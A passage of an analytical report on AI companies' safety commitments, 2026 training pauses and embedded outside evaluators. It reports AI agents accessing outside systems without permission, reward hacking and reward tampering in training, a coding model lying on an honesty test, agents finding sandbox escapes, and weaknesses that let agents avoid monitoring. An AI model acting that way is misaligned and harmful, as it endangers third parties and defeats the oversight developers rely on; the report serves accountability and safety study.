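OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it released the same spring. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better on many tests. This fits the wording of the White House commitments, because the version OpenAI signed covered only models more powerful than the industry's best. Under that wording, a company can release a widely used model that the promise never covers.

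xAI missed a deadline that it had set itself. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final version by 10 May, but did not deliver it on time, as Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, according to Fortune (2025). The final framework appeared in August.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a newsletter article from the watchdog group The Midas Project, Gallagher writes that that framework contained an unusually precise rule. xAI would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it carries out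 tasks by itself, as coding models often do. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking lied 49% of the time, just within the limit.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. The company's Preparedness Framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment for such models. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not seem to meet this requirement, but argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to cover only models that could also work independently for long periods. Gallagher notes that OpenAI said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and another commentator, Steven Adler, did not find the wording ambiguous.

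The same month, Google updated Deep Think, a mode for difficult reasoning problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". The company told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said its further tests had confirmed that the model was safe. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had already been running on 3.1 Pro. Outsiders could not check Google's account because the company had not published the further tests.

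### Promises that companies kept

Some companies did what their safety frameworks required even though the evidence of danger was incomplete. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that companies had taken such precautions against biological weapons, including Anthropic's activation of ASL-3. Anthropic accepted extra work and the risk of blocking legitimate users. But it had made the promise easier to keep by relaxing the ASL-3 security standard earlier the same month.

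OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, examine their models. Anthropic's agreement covered access before and after release. By the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues had found no other signatory that shared non-public information about its models with the government in this way.

Companies also made progress on marking AI-generated content. Amazon said it put a digital watermark in every image and video from its Nova models. OpenAI added marks that resist tampering and built a tool to estimate whether its DALL-E 3 model had made an image. Six of the eight companies that make audio or image models helped run a shared standard for labelling content, so none of them had to solve the problem alone. The researchers checked that these tools existed but did not check how well they worked.

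Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all got full marks for paying outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic, for example, invited researchers to look for jailbreaks that worked across many requests. By 2026, Meta's rewards also covered some catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Anthropic kept one commitment even though it lost a contract as a result. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and the company refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It is harder to know whether customers respect these limits. When reporters asked Amodei about the company's possible role in an American strike on Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the system had been used. He maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's limits, because a person had made the final decision.

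Companies also eventually kept many of their late promises. xAI published its framework, and Google published a longer report on Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. But by June 2026, more than a year after the deadline, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had still not published the frameworks they had promised at Seoul.

### Which promises companies keep

Cost and commercial advantage explain part of the record. All 16 White House signatories described what their models could do, which also helps sell them, but only five published safety evaluations. The same commitment covered both, and outsiders could check both equally easily. But cost doesn't explain everything. Anthropic gave up a military contract, while none of the 16 earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, although doing so would have been cheap for companies of their size.

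A precise promise makes a breach easier to spot but doesn't prevent one. Anyone could see that xAI had missed its 10 May deadline, or that 71.9% was more than 50%. It is often impossible to say whether a company has kept a vague promise, such as "empowering" a safety team. Wang and colleagues gave only two companies credit for that, and other assessors could reasonably have credited more.

In most of the disputes above, the company argued that its promise did not cover the case: GPT-4.1 was not at the frontier, Grok Code Fast 1 was only for coding, GPT-5.3-Codex could not work independently for long enough, and Deep Think was not a new model. Some of these arguments are stronger than others, but each time the company was the first to decide whether its promise applied, and it did so with a product ready to release. A promise therefore needs to define clearly both the models it covers and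 its threshold.

The evidence can't establish that companies keep promises when outsiders can check them, because researchers only learn about breaches they can detect. The security of model weights could be much better or much worse than the scores suggest. It is also unclear how much the promises changed what companies did, since they might have described their models and paid for reports of flaws anyway.

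Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done on each commitment, for example six months after signing. They praise Anthropic for a web page that matches its commitments to its actions. Such reports would make a company's silence about a commitment more informative, because the company would at least have to explain the missing entry. The reports would do less to settle arguments about whether a promise applies, unless someone outside the company could examine the model and decide that question before its release.

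## What companies gave up when they slowed down alone

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly postponed training or releases without waiting for a rival to do the same. OpenAI's pause in September lasted 11 days, while Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public for about four months. The companies gave up time, computing power and probably revenue, but both stayed at the frontier.

Several of the delays affected reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model practises tasks in settings called environments and earns rewards for good results. Three of the pauses followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents accessed outside computer systems or the internet without permission.

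| Date (2026) | Company | What stopped | What prompted it | How long | Who outside could check | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic | Public release of Mythos | Its hacking ability and unfinished safeguards | About four months | Partners had access, but only Anthropic knew when training had ended | Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to training environments, and most new product features | Faulty environments and growing security risks | About a month for the environments | No known outside check | No known response |
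| July–August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its newest models | Incident in July, and early signs of Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | Outside groups examined the incident | Anthropic paused some training too |
| August–September | OpenAI | Parts of Astra's development and release | Tests of its hacking ability | Several weeks | The White House knew of the delay | Anthropic paused some training too |
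| August | Anthropic | Riskier training environments and some cybersecurity tests | Incidents disclosed on 30 July and 4 August | Several weeks, longer for some environments | METR was to review the incidents | OpenAI restarted its largest run |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Incident in September | 11 days | No known outside check of the dates | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
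| Late September | OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | A newer version was out by 26 November | No known outside check | Anthropic and Google released new flagships in November |
| November–January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next flagship | A higher safety standard | At least six weeks | The share prospectus disclosed a delay | OpenAI and Google released new models in November |
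| From 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | Concern about recursive self-improvement | 14 days per model | No known outside check | OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry |

### Delays before anything went wrong

Anthropic gave up the most time over Mythos. In his October reply to Nathan Calvin on X, Amodei said the company had trained a Mythos-class model in February but had not finished its safeguards against cyberattacks (凤凰网, *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路*, 2026). Anthropic let a few partners use it to strengthen cyber defences, then opened it to the public in June. Amodei argued that the four months helped many companies prepare for AI with strong hacking abilities.

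He estimated that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog essay from Tech Trenches. A restricted release can give defenders a head start only while the restriction holds, and the essay reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

According to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*, Amodei also mentioned turning away firms under Chinese control. Mowshowitz agrees that the choices Amodei listed came at substantial cost, but he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public could not see.

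OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of a test result. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra met the threshold and that the new safeguards were good enough to release it. The company at first restricted the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

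This is one of the clearest cases of a company acting differently because of a threshold it had set in advance. OpenAI still judged both the tests and the safeguards itself.

A few weeks later, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a September Reuters report citing The Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by 26 November, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, so the decision may have delayed the company by only weeks.

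Anthropic also delayed pretraining before there was any known harm from the model, which did not yet exist. Amodei said the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that they are replacing outside software with the company's own and improving its training data and environments.

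Anthropic said that no incident had prompted this delay, which was a precaution for the next model. But the company had already seen earlier models misbehave, and there had been incidents at both companies that summer. The delay also came less than three weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for automated research.

### Pauses after an incident

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, more than five weeks after the shutdown. OpenAI presented the pause as proof that it would slow down or stop when it could not make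 a system safe enough, but acknowledged that it "did not halt all research".

Anthropic followed with its own account on 31 August. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had paused reinforcement learning in riskier environments for several weeks, along with outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. Most of this training had resumed by then, but some environments were still on hold pending human review or a better monitoring program.

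OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and had to stop again on 20 September. This time it suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It resumed the work 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. For three weeks, the public could easily have believed that the pause was continuing.

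A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's systems has strong reasons besides safety to pause, including avoiding lawsuits, keeping customers and satisfying regulators. A pause after an incident is therefore weaker evidence that a company will put safety first than a delay nobody demanded. Such a pause also comes too late to prevent the most serious failures. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the August pauses but wanted the next one to come before a loss of control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

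### The 14-day waiting period

The 14-day wait that Anthropic announced on 30 November applies only to models that advance the frontier, and only to research meant to make later models more capable. Staff may use a new model immediately for alignment, security and other safety work. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

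The wait gives the company time to examine a model before the model helps build its successor. Researchers can keep using the old model in the meantime, so the company loses only the extra work they would have done with the new one. If the new model would make research 10% faster, a 14-day wait loses about 1.4 days' worth of work at the old speed. If it would make research 50% faster, the wait loses seven days' worth. These percentages are invented, but they show that the rule slows a company little while each model improves research only slightly, and much more as AI takes over the work.

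That makes the promise harder to keep when it matters most. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's share prospectus, Mowshowitz finds that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it. He concluded from the prospectus, filed in October, that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The November announcements went somewhat further than he expected.

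The rule also depends on the often unclear distinction between capabilities research and safety research. For example, a better method for catching faults in training environments could make a model both safer and more useful. Anthropic decides how to classify each project. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay suggests an evaluator could judge this but does not say that anyone will check the 14 days or keep a public log of what the new model worked on.

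### The cost of six weeks

Amodei calls the six-week delay "substantial" because the leading American developers usually trail one another by only a few months, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between about an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China.

The faster models improve, the more progress a company gives up with each week of delay. WSOC-TV reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks in late 2026 bring as much progress as 12 weeks did the year before. METR's range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, so six weeks would equal about 8 to 18 weeks at the earlier pace.

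But Anthropic's six-week delay applied only to pretraining one model. The company can keep improving its existing models and use the computing power for other work. It has to pay for much of that capacity either way, since it has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

Releasing a model late can quickly reduce a company's sales. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter covered by its prospectus came from models less than six months old. According to the newspaper, Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that less cautious competitors might improve their models faster. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports another warning in the prospectus, that pauses in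 training could delay revenue.

Customers had plenty of new products in the meantime. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and Google released Gemini 4 Carbon. By late November, users were also praising Google's Gemini Neon. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic was also holding back some newer models from general release until it could detect misuse better. None of Anthropic's November products depended on the postponed training run, so any lost sales will come later, when the delayed model would have been ready.

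The earlier delays don't seem to have done lasting damage. Anthropic's newest model ranked first in November, five months after the company opened Mythos to the public. But the company's quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to users' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of Astra. In April, Anthropic also began diverting about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, which may have contributed. Outsiders can't easily separate these causes.

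Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but it is unclear how much of the rise the essay caused, because the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

OpenAI said that stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a total. It did estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power its monitored models use, though the figure varies widely between tasks. The company has to pay for monitoring for as long as it uses the models, so this may eventually cost more than a few weeks without training.

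The 2026 record suggests that a frontier developer can delay by weeks or a few months without falling too far behind. In the earlier break-even example, a careful developer could lose a third of its chance of finishing first before its restraint raised total risk. Nobody knows how much a six-week delay reduces that chance, but given Anthropic's position in November, its earlier delays seem unlikely to have reduced its chance by a third.

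### What companies did with the time

Anthropic's work in the spring is some of the best evidence that slowing down helped. In February, the company noticed signs of reward hacking in a Mythos training run, meaning that the model was earning rewards without doing the task properly. It discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier point. By spring, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. In April, it stopped all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt the system. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after repairing them.

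To test what such faults could do, Anthropic then trained a model on 80 environments that were open to reward hacking. In simulations, this model would attack other systems and tamper with its own rewards to get a high score. The company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment suggests that repairing the environments reduced a real danger, although Anthropic ran the experiment itself and trained the model on far more faulty material than a normal one would see.

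Anthropic's repairs were incomplete. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings, so faulty environments stayed in use. The spring effort also largely overlooked tests run by outside partners, where the company's models caused the incidents it disclosed in the summer. Anthropic suspects that the remaining faults in its training contributed to those incidents.

OpenAI could also point to better results. It built a test in which a model could try to compromise surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this 56% of the time, while OpenAI says Astra never did. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for Sol. But OpenAI credits several long-running research projects for Astra's alignment, so the August delay probably explains only part of the improvement. The poor results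 of GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks later suggest that good behaviour in one version may not carry over to the next.

During the September pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The agents found several ways to escape, which the company closed before it resumed training. It said it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. These findings are useful, but OpenAI had been training models behind the same defences until the pause began.

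### What outsiders could check

People outside the companies can see when a model goes on sale, but usually not when the company finished training it or had planned to release it. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic said around early April that it would not release Mythos publicly. The public could therefore confirm about two months of restraint, and has to rely on Anthropic's account for the rest.

The six-week delay is harder to check because it concerns work inside the company. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic also decides alone when its security and alignment are good enough. The essay describes a pattern of the company warning about danger around the time of product launches or fundraising, although its author admits he cannot prove anyone planned this.

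Anthropic's prospectus partly answers the sceptics. In it, filed on 26 October, the company said it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. This is probably the delay Amodei announced five weeks later. A company can face legal action for a false statement in a prospectus, so even the Tech Trenches essay accepts that Anthropic rescheduled something. Because the filing came before the November essay, the company is also unlikely to have invented the delay for that essay.

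Legal liability does not resolve all of the sceptics' doubts, because the prospectus gave no start date and its warning would remain true even if the extra weeks achieved very little. Amodei's promise to extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January is too vague for a court to enforce. Anthropic could make the promise easier to check by publishing its conditions for starting the run, much as it set strict conditions in the spring for teams to return to normal work. It could also give an outside evaluator the planned dates and computer records of when the run begins.

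Outside scrutiny of OpenAI's pauses was limited too. The company brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine the July incident. In October both said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to avoid monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

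Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", in a passage Mowshowitz quotes approvingly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, made a similar complaint about the August pauses. He told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and that companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent such incidents.

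### How rivals responded

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer, but each was dealing with incidents of its own. Some people in the industry credited the pauses to the employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan also thought the two companies were competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers.

Disclosure had a clearer effect than delay. OpenAI's account of its July incident led Anthropic to investigate its own tests, and Anthropic then reported three incidents of its own. Following OpenAI's example required little of Anthropic and exposed a problem it needed to fix anyway. A company that copies a rival's delay, by contrast, gives up time it could use to catch up.

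There is little sign that any developer made that second choice. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September pause. When Anthropic announced its own delay in November, OpenAI responded within hours with proposals for common limits but did not announce a matching delay.

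## Outside evaluators inside the companies

The public and rival companies have to take OpenAI's word for its 11-day pause and Anthropic's word for its 14-day wait. A company has little reason to respond to a rival's restraint if it doesn't believe the restraint is real, and companies that agree to slow down together need to know that the others are doing so. Outsiders therefore need to be able to check whether a standard is being met, whether it applies to one company or to all of them.

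The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* called the stated commitments of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders ongoing access close to an employee's. He wanted them to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He called this the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would follow.

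By December, Anthropic had let in a team from METR, and OpenAI had signed more limited agreements with four organisations. Google, Meta and xAI had made a looser promise in the White House accord to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

### Testing before release

Outsiders have tested frontier models for years, usually just before a company releases them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such tests as a way to confirm or add to the evidence for the company's claims about dangerous abilities and safeguards.

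A typical example is METR's work (2026) on Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September. For 10 business days, METR could send the model tasks through an API like the one customers use. It set five kinds of task to help judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR did not try to establish whether the model had crossed a threshold in Anthropic's policy or was well aligned.

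Such a test reveals little about how a company trains a model or what its staff do with it before release, when the Hugging Face break-in happened. Its results also may not carry over to real use. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the test settings.

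The investigation of the break-in went further, because OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit examine internal records. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in the end. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

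### Who gets in and what they can see

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic said that evaluators should be experts in frontier models and should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it for money. It also announced that METR had started work.

Six METR employees now have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The evaluators cannot see customer data, confidential exchanges with lawyers or, as a rule, the architecture of the models. Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally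 try to share the details when a question requires them. The six must not share what they learn with other METR researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November. Apollo Research and Transluce, like METR, study how AI models behave. Goodfire develops tools for examining what happens inside models. SecureBio, which works with Anthropic, specialises in biological threats. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture.

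| Company | Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Close to an employee's | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact some kinds of information |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Narrow | Anthropic must approve |
| Anthropic | Accenture (Faculty) | Tests of models and safeguards | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
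| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, records and staff | Two reports, after redactions |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model and records from that run | After redactions |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with approved models, documents and researchers | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
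| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI does not define | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Only METR's position at Anthropic comes close to what the two chief executives promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that just two of OpenAI's four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the staff's Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before they talk substantively. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

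The choice of tasks may matter more than access to Slack. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, although this was the first job on Amodei's list. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, but this would not let it confirm that OpenAI had suspended all its other runs during a pause. OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a broader study. Mowshowitz still welcomes the agreements as useful work that nobody forced OpenAI to commission. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their current agreement with a longer assessment in early 2027.

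### What evaluators can publish

An evaluator that finds a serious problem cannot stop a training run or a release. It can at most tell the public, so its influence depends mostly on its right to publish.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought considerable control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible. It cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, and can remove only narrow kinds of information defined in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text.

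Anthropic had more power over outside reviews under its earlier agreements. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal report and that Anthropic could have blocked their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, an evaluator that knows a company can block its report may write more cautiously from the start.

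OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rule is stricter for what Apollo learns in conversation, such as an engineer's remark that a safeguard often fails. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. That gives OpenAI a reason to answer, though readers may never learn what the engineer said.

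### What greater access has revealed

METR's work on the pace of research at Anthropic gives the best idea so far of what outsiders can learn with more access. Anthropic arranged it before the September pledge and treats it as separate from the embedded team. Over about 11 weeks, METR received internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. Its estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled depended partly on those scores. Mowshowitz notes that anyone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from a jump with Mythos.

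METR also published its doubts about the automated-research threshold before Anthropic said it had met the threshold, so an evaluator with good access can reach an unwelcome conclusion and make it public.

However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. ETV Bharat reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His second reason is a good one, since a safety report that speeds up the race would defeat its purpose. But the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement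 only if METR is independent and competent.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for repeatedly warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that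 he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns. It says an investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that there was a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their open letter (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that the researchers were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*), but OpenAI says the misconduct went further.

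Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not described the breach and says it generally keeps employment matters private. A company needs to prevent leaks, and someone who works closely with evaluators has many opportunities to share too much. But even if the dismissals were justified, they could make evaluation harder. Balesni says former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Evaluators rely on talking with employees, who know which problems the official documents leave out.

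Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. Instead, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, but Korbak now thinks the company wants to "quietly walk back" Altman's promise of employee-like access.

METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with their staff. A written rule about what employees may tell an evaluator would protect careful employees and make a real breach easier to prove.

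### Who pays and who knows whom

METR doesn't accept payment from the companies it evaluates. Its money comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Companies do give it free use of their models, which it needs for evaluations and also uses for other research, as Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

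CNBC (2026) reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments from donors in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But such funding depends on donors' continuing interest, and Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a common fund.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, saying the work is too urgent to wait for a better system. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion each in AI safety over five years. They have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Goodfire's independence is also questionable because OpenAI reportedly considered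 buying it for more than $5 billion, although Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

Personal ties are harder to avoid in such a small field. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Karnofsky worked with METR before he joined Anthropic. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has there. These ties don't show that METR has softened a finding, and its November report suggests that it is willing to embarrass Anthropic. But they would matter to a reader deciding whether to trust a reassuring report with most of the evidence missing.

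The comparison with accountants also shows that payment is only part of the problem. Companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, but the law requires the audit, sets rules about independence and gives the auditor agreed standards to apply. An AI company can decide whether to have an evaluator and what the evaluator will examine.

Anthropic prefers to compare its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Those examiners answer to a government, which can act on what they find. Amodei now wants a law requiring embedded evaluators, and OpenAI says it would prefer federal rules on independent assessments.

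### How much six people can check

Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time employees. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier laboratory. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and leave something important unreviewed, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get whole teams of examiners who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades.

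More staff would not solve every difficulty. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a very capable model might try to escape human control, and training may simply have taught it to do well on the existing tests. Companies also rarely make claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, so evaluators can offer informed opinions, but two equally good evaluators might disagree.

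Promises about pacing are much easier to check, because computer records can show when a training run starts and, in most cases, what a new model worked on during a waiting period. Checking them takes little theory and few people. The findings would reveal almost nothing useful to competitors, so Anthropic would have little reason to redact them. METR's embedded team seems well placed to publish them, and a rival would want to see them before slowing down itself.

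## Agreements among rival developers and competition law

A developer that could confirm its rivals were slowing down might agree to slow down with them. Developers could make such an agreement without new legislation, and they already cooperate in weaker ways. A more binding agreement gives them less reason to race, but it also looks more like an agreement between rivals to restrict output, which competition law (antitrust law in the United States) forbids.

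### From shared research to a common limit

The weakest form of cooperation is sharing research and information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety and industry standards, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Members still decide for themselves what to build and when.

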